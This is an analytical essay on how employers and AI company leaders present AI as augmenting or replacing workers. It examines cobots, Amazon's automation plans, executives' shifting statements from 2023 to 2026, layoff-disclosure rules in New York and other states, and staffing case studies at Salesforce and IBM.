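People who offer this reassurance concede that workers will lose their jobs, which most reassurances leave out. It comforts listeners by making the loss look avoidable, since anybody can learn to use the tool. Learning it is probably good advice for one radiologist deciding what to do next year, but it can't protect the profession, because the advantage disappears once everyone has learned. After that, the number of radiologists depends on how many scans arrive and how many each person can read, which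 the slogan doesn't address. The slogan also shifts attention from employers' decisions to what workers haven't learned, so a person who loses her job appears to have failed to keep up. Baldwin compared AI to a lawn mower or a power drill, which makes a job easier without replacing the person using it. That is true for the person pushing the mower, but the comparison leaves out anyone the gardening firm no longer needs.

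A company selling AI tools gains from the slogan, since every anxious worker is a possible customer. But the slogan's best-known early users were professionals talking to their own colleagues, and Langlotz backed it with evidence. He showed a graph of bank tellers and cash machines increasing together, and he recalled that people had expected clear MRI images to make radiologists unnecessary. In a 2019 editorial, he called the slogan "the right answer" to the wrong question, as RSNA's *Will Artificial Intelligence Replace Radiologists?* reports. By 2024 he considered the fears unfounded.

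### From the first cobots to Amazon's warehouses

The word "cobot", short for collaborative robot, was first used for a machine that did collaborate with people. In the 1990s Michael Peshkin and Edward Colgate, mechanical engineers at Northwestern University, went to work on the line at a General Motors pickup-truck plant in Fort Wayne, Indiana. "It got very tiring very quickly", Peshkin recalled in an early article on the Northwestern University website. In *Cobots*, Akella, Peshkin and Colgate (1997) describe the gap they wanted to fill. A typical car plant used several hundred robots to build and paint the frame, but people still did most of the final assembly, fitting doors, transmissions and instrument panels.

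The worker pushes the cobot's load by a handle, and sensors measure how hard. The cobot rolls on a wheel that a motor can steer but not drive. A computer sets the wheel's angle so that the load slides along a safe path, as if against an invisible wall. According to an account on the Northwestern University site, this design spares people physical strain and preserves their ability to see, feel and react. The worker has control because the motor cannot drive the wheel. Nothing moves unless she pushes, and she can check this by letting go of the handle.

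Peshkin and Colgate first called their invention a "programmable constraint machine". According to Northwestern Engineering's *Twenty Years Later, Cobots Co-Opt Assembly Lines* (2016), they offered $50 to the member of their laboratory who could think of a friendlier name, and a postdoctoral researcher, Brent Gillespie, won with "cobot". On 1 January 2000 the *Wall Street Journal* listed "cobot" among its words for the new millennium and defined it as a robot designed to help workers "instead of replacing them".

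The meaning of "cobot" then widened. Manufacturers now sell powered robots as cobots even if nobody steers them, as long as people can safely work close to them without a fence because the machines are light, have rounded edges or limit their own speed and force. In 2018 a parts factory in St. Joseph, Michigan, was using a cobot to help package finished parts, a task the machine operators used to do. The company estimated that this saved $150,000 a year. The operators had more time to change tools and measure parts, and they earned bonuses as productivity rose. By this report's definitions, the factory had automated a task, and the workers who remained seem to have benefited.

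In October 2025 the *New York Times* reported on internal strategy papers from Amazon, the second-largest corporate employer in the United States. According to heise online's *Amazon.com apparently hopes to replace 600.000 US employees with robots*, the company's robotics team was working to automate 75 per cent of operations. The papers projected that Amazon could avoid hiring more than 600,000 people in the US by 2033 while selling twice as many products. By 2027 it could avoid 160,000 hires and save about 30 cents on each item it delivered. The papers also discussed using "advanced technology" in public instead of "automation" and "AI", and "cobot" instead of "robot".

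Amazon replied that the papers reflected one team's view and did not represent its hiring strategy. A spokeswoman, Kelly Nantel, called the resulting picture "incomplete and misleading" and pointed to plans to fill 250,000 positions for the holiday season. Amazon also denied telling employees to avoid any terms. The first point is reasonable, since large companies draft many plans they never carry out, although this team was the one developing the robots. The holiday jobs are weak evidence about hiring in 2033. A team could also propose softer words without Amazon telling employees to avoid the old ones.

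The 600,000 figure refers to future hires, and *Amazon automation plans could displace 600,000 jobs by 2033* notes that the papers did not explicitly indicate whether current employees faced layoffs. This makes the papers easier to reconcile with what Amazon's executives had said publicly. Del Rey (2025), in *Amazon's layoffs and leaked AI plans beg the question*, recalls asking Tye Brady, chief technologist of Amazon Robotics, whether a warehouse with 1,000 employees might have fewer as the robots improved. "Not less", Brady said. He expected more robots to bring more orders and to give people more errors to fix and more machines to maintain. If orders double and the warehouse still has 1,000 people, Brady is right, but Amazon has also avoided hiring perhaps 1,000 more. The 20 offices that the Bureau of Labor Statistics studied in the 1950s had kept their promises to current staff in a similar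 way, by eliminating jobs that new hires would have filled.

Amazon continued to present its robots as partners to its workers. In the week of the *Times* report, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon's latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025) announced on the company's website a set of coordinated robot arms and an AI system for managers that would "work alongside" employees. Amazon stopped using the arms within months, and added a note that their underlying technology would "continue to support employees". A year later Ofori Agboka, an Amazon vice-president responsible for personnel, described workers beside the newest robots as "excited and energized". *Amazon's HR Leader On How Robots Will Work With Humans* (Koetsier, 2026) adds that Amazon's leaders emphasise that human teammates will always be crucial, even as automation may reduce future hiring. Both statements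 are compatible with almost any number of employees.

### The charge of augmentation-washing

Amazon's papers are the main example in Fox and Shorey's essay on augmentation-washing. They model the term on greenwashing, the use of friendly branding to hide environmental harm. Fox and Shorey argue that many so-called cobots organise labour around the machine's limitations. People stand by to clear jams, guide fragile equipment and step in when the machine fails, all at a pace the machine sets. Their everyday example is the self-checkout, where both shoppers and staff end up assisting the till. They cite patent analyses and their own fieldwork in the waste industry. They see the same pattern in office work, where companies have laid off copywriters and other companies then hire them as freelancers to rewrite AI's output.

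The essay makes two accusations that need different evidence. The first is that the work gets harder and workers have less say in it. Anyone can investigate this by visiting the workplace, and it would matter even if every executive were sincere. The second is that the talk of partnership is a "strategic misdirection", which is a claim about intentions. For Amazon, the evidence of intent is largely documents whose status the company disputes, and someone could propose saying "cobot" while believing that the robots help.

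Such words can reasonably be taken as a statement of what the designers want. Peshkin and Colgate chose and even paid for a friendlier name, but only after building a machine that could not move a load by itself. Some of Amazon's designs also match the wording. Del Rey reports that Vulcan, a robot with a sense of touch, stows and picks items on the top and bottom shelves, while people handle the rest. Workers have to climb and stoop to reach those shelves, so it makes sense to start there if the aim is to reduce strain. A public statement of purpose can also be useful inside a company. An IBM engineer who thinks a product cuts people out of a decision can quote the company's first principle to her manager, which she couldn't do if IBM had only promised higher productivity.

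But a good aim doesn't determine how an employer will use the machine. Amazon's earlier robots saved some workers miles of walking a day, but Del Rey notes that the company at times also raised hourly targets for picking and stowing, which may have made repetitive-strain injuries more likely. According to Koetsier, Amazon's rate of recordable injuries and illnesses fell by 43 per cent over six years. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much of the fall was due to the robots and how much to other changes in the warehouses.

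Fox and Shorey propose reserving the word "cobot" for technology with measurable benefits to workers, such as a slower pace, more autonomy, better safety or more meaningful work. They also object to calling software a "coworker" or "teammate", and note that the Pennsylvania governor's administration has ruled out describing an AI system as an employee. The original cobot would easily qualify under their rule. An Amazon robot might qualify in one warehouse but not in another with higher targets. This makes the label awkward to apply to a machine, but it reflects the fact that a robot's effect on workers depends partly on the targets they have to meet.

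### What happens when people hear the promise

The best-known experiments on the promise that a human stays in charge concern patients. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge tested in a series of studies whether people would accept care from a machine. In the first, they offered 228 students a free stress assessment. About 40 per cent signed up when a doctor would carry it out, and about 27 per cent when a computer would, although the researchers described doctor and computer as equally accurate.

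Later studies traced the reluctance to a worry that the machine would overlook what was particular to each patient. People who thought of themselves as more unusual were more reluctant. In the ninth study, the resistance disappeared when AI only supported a doctor's decision instead of replacing it. It also disappeared when the researchers described the machine's care as personalised, with no mention of a doctor. So human authority is one way to answer this worry, and patients may care about it less for its own sake than the phrase "a human decides" implies.

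Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) reanalysed the data and found that people preferred the human when both providers had performed equally well in the past, but clearly preferred the AI when they knew it had done better. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020), in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute*, replied that their claim had always been about choices with all else equal, and that patients weigh their dislike of AI against other considerations. On both accounts, a hospital with a more accurate machine could win patients over by publishing its results, without promising that a doctor will decide.

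These experiments are a limited guide to corporate language. The participants were judging care they would receive, and a radiologist worried about her job might react differently to the same description. The descriptions in the ninth study also differed in who makes the decision, so the study can't show whether a friendlier name such as "cognitive" or "Copilot" would have any effect by itself.

The result helps explain why companies find the promise attractive. Participants' resistance disappeared once they read that a doctor would have a role, before they could see how a doctor would perform it. NYU Stern, the business school where Bonezzi taught, concluded that getting physicians to "verify and endorse" the machine's recommendations would be key to building trust. But a doctor may be able to endorse a recommendation just by signing it, without the time and attention needed to verify it,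 and a patient can't tell from the description which she will get.

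## How the message changes with the audience

Companies selling AI have to satisfy audiences that want different things. Investors and corporate buyers pay for labour saved, or for more output from the same staff, while workers, voters and regulators would rather hear that AI helps people do their jobs. In a hospital, for example, the finance director wants to know how many hours of doctors' time the machine will save, but a patient may want to hear that a doctor will decide. A reader commenting on Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's blog, wrote that a company has to argue that AI can do some work more cheaply than humans to win customers or investors, and that it will create jobs to keep "the Luddites" from crushing its business.

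A company can honestly argue both that AI will take over some work and that it will increase the demand for other work, since both may be true. But from 2023 to 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies shifted so far between these arguments that the date and audience of each statement matter.

### Microsoft's two messages

In February 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive of Microsoft AI, told the *Financial Times* that most of the tasks done by lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff would be "fully automated" within 12 to 18 months. TechSpot reported that Microsoft expected to win a large share of the corporate market with what Suleyman called "professional-grade AGI", meaning AI that can do almost everything a human professional does. For corporate buyers, the forecast was a reason to become a customer.

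That spring, graduating students booed speakers who mentioned AI. Some of these students were presumably about to enter the professions Suleyman had listed. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, answered the graduates in a blog post. Gizmodo's *The CEOs are No Longer (Publicly) Threatening to Replace Humans With AI* quotes him telling them that they were "better equipped to move forward" than older people, who had decades of habits to unlearn. He spoke of agency, ambition and dignity, "all fulfilled through work and technology that gives us purpose".

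In June, Suleyman told The Verge that people had misread him. "I said 'tasks'", he said, and "So that does not mean jobs". He had indeed said "tasks", which Fortune (2026) turned into a warning that law and business graduates had 18 months before they were out of luck. But he made this clarification almost four months after the February interview, and with much milder examples. In February he had spoken of most of what an accountant does at a computer. In June he mentioned sending emails and putting together PowerPoint slides. The clarification also doesn't apply to his 2024 remark at Davos that AI models are "fundamentally labor-replacing tools".

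### How Altman, Amodei and Huang changed their tone

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, was emphasizing different points to different audiences as early as 2023. In June that year, an interviewer in India asked him whether the country's many rote office workers should worry. Fortune (2023) reports that Altman granted that "some jobs will go away" but dwelt on unmet demand. Even if AI made every software developer three times as efficient, he said, the world would still want more software than they could write. A month later he told *The Atlantic* that many people working on AI "pretend that it's only going to be good" and only a supplement to workers. "Jobs are definitely going to go away, full stop", he said (quoted in Fortune, 2024). The two answers don't contradict each other, but the one he gave in India was probably more reassuring to worried workers.

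Altman kept warning for almost three more years, usually while offering some reassurance. *Sam Altman says Gen Z are the 'luckiest' kids in history* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that Altman expected some classes of jobs to "totally go away" but also said he would feel lucky to be graduating at that moment. In March 2026 he still predicted that the next few years would be "a painful adjustment" (Fortune, 2026).

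On 26 May, Altman told a Commonwealth Bank of Australia conference that AI would not bring a global "jobs apocalypse", according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman says AI unlikely to lead to 'jobs apocalypse'* (2026). The bank's own account, *We try to think out loud* (2026), reports that he rated OpenAI's record as roughly right on technology and "pretty wrong on the social and economic implications". He had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level office jobs by then, and he was "delighted to be wrong". His admission is a good reason to trust his earlier timing less, but it is weak evidence about what more capable systems will do.

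Altman also changed his answer to the fear of losing control. In October 2025 he said he would be ashamed if OpenAI were not the first big company with an AI chief executive. By July 2026 he was saying that people don't really want one, because they want to know who makes a company's decisions and whom to hold responsible. *奥特曼承认：高估了AI抢饭碗！黄仁勋：失业论完全搞反了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, adds that he had let an AI answer his messages under the signature "Sam's AI", then went back to writing them himself because people cared about dealing with a person. But his 2025 version also had a human handling the company's public side while the AI made decisions. A human chief executive could approve whatever the AI proposed without checking it, as a doctor can with a recommendation.

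Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave the starkest warning in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), where he said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 per cent. He urged companies and governments to stop "sugar-coating" this. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, dates his change of message to 5 May 2026, at a briefing that Anthropic held for financial firms in New York. According to 腾讯科技's *奥特曼认错、阿莫迪改口* (2026), Amodei shared a stage that month with Jamie Dimon, who runs JPMorgan Chase, and argued that even if AI automated 90 per cent of a workflow, the remaining 10 per cent would create new demand for labour and each person would produce several times as much.

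Amodei's briefing doesn't fit the simple theory of incentives well, because his audience was potential customers and he could have promised them a smaller payroll. But a customer such as a bank's chief executive also has to explain the purchase to employees.

Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips that AI runs on, probably changed his message least. Gizmodo contrasts his earlier aim of creating technology so that "nobody has to program" with his complaint in 2026 that scaring people away from software engineering will leave the world short of engineers. But he followed the first remark by saying that everybody was now a programmer, so he was not forecasting layoffs. In July 2026 he told an audience of start-up founders that the story of AI destroying jobs was exactly backwards. He said that software engineers had increased in number by about 10 per cent in a year and radiology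 jobs by about 20 per cent over several years, though he accepted that some occupations would vanish. 新智元 points out that he was assuming employers use the savings to take on more work.

### Public pressure or new evidence

凤凰网科技's *美国科技巨头态度突变* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report, cites David Autor, who gives two possible explanations for the softer message. Executives may have noticed that the labour market was changing more slowly than they had expected. They may also have realised that announcing that their new product will wreck the economy is terrible for business.

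Plenty of evidence supports the business motive. Gizmodo cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which more than half of Americans were concerned that AI would put someone in their household out of work, and an NBC poll in which 26 per cent viewed AI positively and nearly twice as many viewed it negatively. Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley found that 77 per cent of technology founders wanted the United States to accelerate AI innovation as fast as possible, compared with about half of Republicans and about 30 per cent of Democrats.

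OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, came close to stating the motive. In 2025 he thought it important to "really be straight up" about the groups AI might displace. In 2026 he described a problem of persuasion, though he may have believed everything he said. He complained that some of the conversation was "not necessarily responsible" and said OpenAI needed to do a much better job of explaining why AI would be "really good" for people and their families.

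Two other pressures, opposition to data centres and plans to go public, explain less of the companies' reassurance about jobs than they seem to. Opponents have had some success in blocking the data centres AI companies need, and in July 2026 New York State halted construction of large ones for a year. But according to the headline in News 12's *Gov. Hochul launches feedback sessions for workers impacted by AI* (2026), the reason was energy and climate risks, which reassurance about jobs would not remove. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed to go public by June. A planned share sale gives a company a reason to avoid public anger, but also a reason to tell investors how much labour its product can replace.

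One reason to think the change of mind was honest is that people with less to gain from it changed their minds too. In a survey by the consultancy EY-Parthenon, the share of chief executives who thought AI investment would lead to large layoffs fell from about 46 per cent in January 2025 to 20 per cent in May 2026. Most of these executives presumably buy AI rather than sell it, so a hostile poll about AI gave them little reason to change their answer. The AI companies could also truthfully cite the employment figures. In July, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued in an essay that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment. Fortune (2026) described the essay as in sharp tension with Amodei's warnings, but McCrory was describing what had happened so far, and Amodei's forecast runs until 2030.

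The timing somewhat supports the business motive. Altman went from "painful adjustment" to "delighted" between March and May, and new evidence from the American labour market is unlikely to explain so large a change in that time. Several of his rivals changed their tone within weeks of him. Most likely, the mild employment data had been available for a while and public hostility made executives keener to mention them.

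Journalists also made the shift in message look larger than it was, as Fortune did with Suleyman's "tasks". Mousicos (2026) writes in *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative* that Amodei had predicted AI could wipe out all white-collar jobs, but Amodei had spoken of half of entry-level white-collar jobs.

### Those who kept warning

The same week Altman appeared in Australia, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah told a conference on AI ethics at the Vatican that there was "a real possibility that AI will displace human labor at very large scale", according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026). Amodei wrote in a June essay that lasting job losses remained possible, and that he had given his warning so that policymakers and companies would have a better chance to adapt, not to become a prophet of doom.

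The warnings are some evidence of Anthropic's sincerity, because it was repeating them to a hostile public while preparing to sell shares. But they can also help the company. Saying that a product may displace workers on a huge scale implies that it is extremely powerful, which can impress investors as well as alarm ministers.

Amodei's critics think the warnings themselves do harm. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, has long predicted that AI will create jobs, and said in May that people fear for their work because clever people keep telling them to. Huang says that earlier predictions of doom discouraged people from becoming radiologists, and that there are now too few. Amodei worries that people who hear only reassurance won't prepare. Which mistake does more harm depends on how many jobs AI eventually takes, and that is what they disagree about.

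### Blaming AI for layoffs

Employers can exaggerate in the other direction. A company that cuts staff because sales are poor may prefer to tell shareholders that AI has made it more efficient. A reader's comment under Newport's essay quotes Huang saying that executives link layoffs to AI "to sound smart". If the quotation is accurate, his claim is also somewhat suspect, because he would rather not have his chips associated with his customers' layoffs.

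Employers in the United States blamed AI for 142,393 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025. The figures come from Challenger, Gray and Christmas, a firm that tracks layoffs, and are reported in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026). AI accounted for 21 per cent of all the cuts the firm counted in 2026. Andy Challenger of the firm said that AI was "back in a big way" in November after three quiet months, and that insurers and makers of consumer products had joined technology companies in citing it. So employers were still blaming AI six months after the people selling it had softened their message. But the firm records the reasons companies give, and a company can blame AI for job cuts without having installed any.

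Amazon has at times given AI as a reason for employing fewer people and at other times denied it. In 2025 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said AI would reduce the company's workforce over the next few years. When Amazon later cut 16,000 people, it said the cuts were meant to remove layers of management and revive its culture, and had nothing to do with using AI. In February 2026 Jassy talked about AI's potential to create jobs. AI could explain some of the cuts and restructuring others, but nobody outside the company can tell which.

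People can lose their jobs because of AI even when it can't yet do their work, if their employer cuts staff to pay for data centres. 凤凰网科技 notes that executives have been promising new jobs while companies lay people off to free money for AI. In May 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook, began cutting 8,000 jobs. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has since said that there should in theory be more jobs if companies raise people's productivity faster than they automate.

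A threat to replace workers is no more reliable than a promise to help them. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, predicted in 2025 that AI would replace almost half of America's white-collar workers. 腾讯科技 reports that Ford has since hired hundreds more engineers because it needed technical experts to check the quality of its automated tools' output. Some other companies that had acted on such predictions were backtracking by May 2025, according to Axios' *Ready or not, AI is starting to replace people* (2025).

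### New York's checkbox

New York State's version of the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires larger employers to notify the state before a mass layoff. Since March 2025, the state has asked on the notification form whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoff. An employer that ticks the box must name the technology.

After just over a year, more than 160 companies had filed notices and none had ticked the box, according to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026). They gave reasons such as economic conditions, lost contracts, bankruptcy and relocation. In December 2026, Giella reported that no notice had cited AI in the year after the change.

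A count of zero is hard to accept at face value, although AI may not have been causing mass layoffs in New York. The question covers all automation, which employers were introducing long before chatbots. If automation had contributed to one layoff in twenty, about eight of the 160 companies should have said so. When the governor announced the plan, Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) warned that employers might be reluctant to admit such cuts, even though executives and investors were generally enthusiastic about AI's potential to increase profits.

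Employers may have left the boxes empty for reasons other than concealment. The legislature never amended the law to match the form, so they may think the answer is optional. The form also leaves them to decide what counts as automation and whether it must be the main cause or only one of several. The employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb told Giella that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" until someone settles those points.

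Challenger's count and New York's are not directly comparable, because one covers job cuts nationwide and the other covers notices in one state, and a few big employers can account for a large share of the cuts. Still, it is striking that employers cite AI so freely in one setting and never in the other. A company's statements about replacing or augmenting its workers are weak evidence of what it has deployed or will deploy, and better evidence of what it thinks its listeners want to hear.

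Other states are now asking for more information. Connecticut's rule linking layoff notices to AI took effect in October 2026. California's governor signed a similar law on 30 September, which applies from July 2027 and requires the state to publish quarterly totals. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* notes that the California law leaves existing thresholds and penalties unchanged, so it will still miss smaller layoffs. It will also miss vacancies that companies leave unfilled, like those in Weinberg's offices.

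New York's legislature has passed a bill aimed at that gap, the AI Labor Information Act. It would require publicly traded companies and firms with more than 50 employees to report every year on their use of AI, including human oversight. They would have to count the workers AI displaced, the jobs it created and the positions they chose not to refill because of it. According to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026), the bill's sponsors were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it in late August. The reports would be far more informative than a checkbox, but employers would still decide for themselves which vacancies to attribute to AI.

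## How a tool for workers comes to replace them

New York's bill would make employers count the positions they left unfilled because of AI. An employer that wanted to do this honestly would have to estimate how many people it needs with the AI and how many it would have needed without it. A short formula is enough for a rough answer:

Staff needed = old staff × (1 + growth in volume) × (1 − share handled by AI) ÷ (1 + productivity gain of the rest)

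If customers bring more work, the company needs proportionally more people. It then subtracts the share of the work that AI handles alone and divides the rest by its workers' speedup. The table applies this, with illustrative percentages, to a support department of 9,000 people, the former size of Salesforce's.

| What the software does | Staff needed if volume is flat | Staff needed if volume grows 10% | Growth needed to keep all 9,000 jobs |
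|---|---|---|---|
| Makes each person 15% faster | 7,800 | 8,600 | 15% |
| Handles half the work alone | 4,500 | 4,950 | 100% |
| Does both | 3,900 | 4,300 | 130% |

Even if the tool only augments workers by making them faster, the department has nearly 1,200 more people than it needs unless customers bring more work.

The more of the work AI does alone, the more output has to grow to keep the same number of people employed. Output has to double if AI does half the work, quadruple if it does three-quarters, and grow tenfold if it does 90 per cent. Dario Amodei argued in May 2026 that the last 10 per cent of an automated workflow would create new demand for labour. It may, but it will employ as many people as before only if customers want ten times as much of the product.

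Demand for some products might grow. Sam Altman's example was software, because he thought the world wanted far more of it than programmers could write. Demand for customer support is less likely to grow, because people contact it when something has gone wrong, and companies want fewer problems. Instant answers may still lead customers to ask some questions that they would never have waited in a queue to ask.

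The number of workers a department still needs depends on the share of working time AI takes over, but companies usually publish the share of cases it handles. If AI takes the easier half of the cases, and those used to fill only a third of the working day, the department of 9,000 still needs 6,000 people, not 4,500.

### Salesforce's support department

Marc Benioff had already stopped hiring support agents, software engineers and lawyers at Salesforce when Kahn asked him in July 2025 whether the company was moving its support staff into other roles or shrinking the workforce. "I'm constantly moving people around and reshaping the company", Benioff answered, without giving a number. He said that humans were "not going away", and that he ran a company of 75,000 people and couldn't figure out how to replace them wholesale.

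*Fortune* published the interview on 30 July. About a month later, Benioff gave the figures on the podcast that amount to a 44 per cent fall in the size of the support department.

Salesforce has not made clear when the number of support staff fell. Outlook Business' *AI Agents Replaced 4,000 Customer Support Jobs at Salesforce* puts the fall in the eight months before the podcast, while Benioff compared the department with its size a year earlier. If the number fell steadily over eight months, about 6,000 people worked there when Kahn interviewed him, or slightly fewer if it fell steadily over a year. Benioff also told Kahn that support costs were down by 17 per cent. A steady eight-month fall would have lowered average staffing for the first half of 2025 by about the same percentage, but he didn't explain how he measured the saving, so the match may be a coincidence.

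Whichever timetable is right, the department had already lost perhaps a third of its people when Kahn asked whether it was shrinking, and Benioff did not mention this. That omission is hard to excuse, even if he sincerely doubted there would be mass unemployment across the economy.

According to Salesforce, few of the people who left its support team lost their jobs. In an article about its workforce, the company wrote that the team had shrunk "through attrition and redeployment". Morgan, in *AI Agents Drive 4,000 Job Cuts in Salesforce Support Division*, points out that Benioff spoke of having "rebalanced" his headcount and that no filing or press release confirmed 4,000 layoffs.

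The speed of the reduction makes this hard to accept as a full account. Salesforce says it moved "hundreds" of people to other work. Even if that means 900, more than 3,000 others left the department some other way. If 15 per cent of support staff quit every year and the company replaced none of them, going from 9,000 to 5,000 would take about three and a half years. Salesforce took one year at most. Perhaps people were leaving much faster, or some of the "heads" were contractors whose contracts could lapse, or the company dismissed more people than its account implies. The offices that Weinberg studied in the 1950s took nearly three years to install a computer, which is a large part of why they could avoid layoffs.

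The redeployment seems to have been real and fairly thoughtful. Salesforce (2026), in an article by Nate Nelson, describes a support engineer named Ankita Piludaria who moved to contract renewals and had to learn about pricing and revenue targets. When customers gave technical faults as their reason for leaving, she knew how to get the faults fixed. The company let people train during working hours. It also moved some support engineers into work on the AI agents, whereas Weinberg's offices gave very few of their new computer jobs to the clerks who had lost work. Salesforce chose these stories, and people who left without another job don't appear in them.

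### How much of it was the AI?

Benioff said AI agents and people were each handling half of customer conversations. Salesforce's revenue was then growing by about 10 per cent a year. If support work grew at the same rate and AI took half of it, the formula gives 4,950 people, close to the 5,000 he reported.

Other figures from the company fit less well. Kahn reports that AI resolved 85 per cent of customer-service inquiries, and Salesforce's later articles put the rate at 63 per cent. With the same growth, the department would need only about 3,700 people if it had lost 63 per cent of its work, and about 1,500 if it had lost 85 per cent. Salesforce kept more people than either figure implies, most likely because the AI resolved the quick questions and left the slow ones to people. The rates may also count different things, such as only the questions customers put to the AI first.

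Some people doubted that the AI could do this much. Mitchell (2025), in *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps*, reports that a former employee accused Benioff of lying and called the company's AI "not ready for primetime". When financial analysts pressed Benioff about the cut, he talked about the chance to "reduce everybody's support cost". Salesforce calls itself "customer zero" for Agentforce, its product for building AI agents, so a smaller support department also helps advertise the product. That gave him a reason to credit the AI with reductions that had other causes. But he also said that customers were about as satisfied with the AI as with people. If that is right, the AI was doing a good deal of real work.

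ServiceNow, a competitor with similar software, apparently made a different choice. Mitchell reports that, according to industry observers, it kept its headcount steady while AI dealt with 75 per cent of support queries. By the formula, keeping the same staff busy with support would take four times as many queries as before. More probably, many of the queries were trivial or would never have reached a person, and ServiceNow gave its staff other things to do. The observers' account is second-hand, but it shows the formula's limit: the formula estimates how many people a company needs for a given amount of work, while managers decide what to do with anyone it no longer needs.

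### Salesforce in 2026

Salesforce as a whole had grown, from just over 76,400 employees to 83,334 in the year to the end of January 2026, according to its *Form 10-K* (2026). Some of the increase came from buying the data-management company Informatica that winter. Salesforce was also hiring in sales and in professional services, where engineers help customers set up AI agents. It told investors that automation let support engineers "augment and scale their time in a more valuable way", but did not mention how many fewer of them there were. In May a senior official was still saying that Salesforce would augment people and not replace them, according to Rediff's *Salesforce To Create 'Digital Labour Platforms', Not Replace Humans* (2026).

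Sales is the best evidence for Benioff's optimism. He told the podcast that in 26 years Salesforce had failed to call back more than 100 million potential customers because it didn't have enough people. AI agents now hold more than 10,000 conversations a week with potential customers and pass the promising ones to salespeople. Nobody used to do this work, and it gives the salespeople more deals to close.

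The engineers are a more worrying case. In June, Benioff said that Salesforce would hire no more software engineers in the following year and credited a 30 per cent rise in productivity, according to Tech Times' *Salesforce Will Not Hire More Software Engineers Next Year* (2026). The company had used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, to finish in 13 days a migration that it had expected to take 231. These engineers are in the same position as the support staff who became 15 per cent faster, but with a larger gain. If they all get 30 per cent faster, Salesforce needs 30 per cent more engineering work to keep them all busy.

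Salesforce's business was not growing that quickly. It reported quarterly revenue of $11.3 billion in August, up 11 per cent on the year, but $456 million of that came from Informatica (Salesforce, 2026). Without Informatica, growth was about 6 per cent. Revenue is a crude measure of how much software a company wants to write, and cheaper programming may lead Salesforce to write much more. Still, one would expect a hiring freeze from these numbers even if no AI could do an engineer's whole job.

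Salesforce also dismissed people in 2026, though far fewer than had left the support department. It cut fewer than 1,000 jobs early in the year, some of them in the Agentforce team itself, and then 86 in California, effective in August. *Salesforce cuts 133 more jobs in its third 2026 round* (Stan, 2026) describes a further cut that fell heavily on engineers. The company did not mention AI in its filings for that round, and those dismissed included a vice-president of sustainability, whose work an AI agent is unlikely to have taken over. Together these cuts amount to at most about 1.5 per cent of the workforce. In November, employees discussed another round, and *Salesforce Suffers Stock Slide Amid Layoffs Report, Cyberattack* (Silverman) notes that Salesforce had not disclosed its size.

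AI can also be expensive to use. Silverman reports that Salesforce set monthly limits on employees' use of AI after some of them ran up charges of thousands of dollars a month. An employer gains from giving work to AI only if the AI costs less than the person who did the work before, and the staffing formula doesn't account for this.

### IBM's forecast and what followed

IBM had been promising since 2017 that its AI would augment people. In May 2023 Arvind Krishna, Ginni Rometty's successor as chief executive, told Bloomberg that he expected to pause or slow hiring for back-office jobs. About 26,000 IBM employees worked in roles that did not involve dealing with customers, in areas such as human resources (Ford, 2023, *IBM's CEO expects A.I. to be so good at back office work*). Krishna could "easily see" AI and automation replacing 30 per cent of those jobs, or about 7,800, over five years.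 A spokesperson said that part of any reduction would come from not replacing people who left.

Later that year Krishna told CNBC that AI meant "you can get the same work done with fewer people". ITPro's *IBM’s CEO just said the quiet part out loud* reports that he insisted in the same interview that "It's absolutely not displacing, it's augmenting". But if a department does the same work with fewer people, some of its staff have to leave it. Krishna seems to have meant that they would find other work in a growing economy, because he went on to talk about creating more GDP. That is a respectable argument, but a payroll clerk could not learn from it whether she would keep her own job.

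The common claim that IBM laid off 8,000 workers because of AI is wrong. It probably comes from rounding up the 7,800 jobs in Krishna's five-year forecast and mistaking the forecast for layoffs that had already happened. A headline in *Entrepreneur* magazine also wrongly described the 7,800 jobs as "nearly 30%" of IBM's workforce. They were 30 per cent of its back-office jobs, and equal to about 3 per cent of the 260,000 people it then employed. IBM was laying off about 5,000 people in 2023, but it had announced those layoffs before Krishna made his forecast.

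Krishna has confirmed far fewer replacements. In May 2025 he told the *Wall Street Journal* that AI had taken over the work of several hundred human-resources employees. *IBM Replaced Hundreds of HR Workers With AI, According to Its CEO* (Shibu, 2025) adds that an IBM agent called AskHR had automated 94 per cent of simple personnel tasks, such as requests for holiday or a pay statement. If IBM had been cutting at an even pace towards the 7,800 jobs in Krishna's forecast, it would have removed about 3,100 by then. But his figure of several hundred covered only human resources, so it doesn't show whether IBM was behind the forecast.

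Krishna also said that IBM's total employment had risen, because the savings let it hire more programmers, marketers and salespeople. The totals are consistent with this, as IBM had about 270,300 employees at the end of 2024, about 10,000 more than when he made the forecast. But they don't show how much of the growth the savings paid for, or whether anybody from human resources got one of the new jobs. The manufacturers' association's 1954 count of chauffeurs and teamsters also didn't show whether the workers who lost their old jobs got the new ones.

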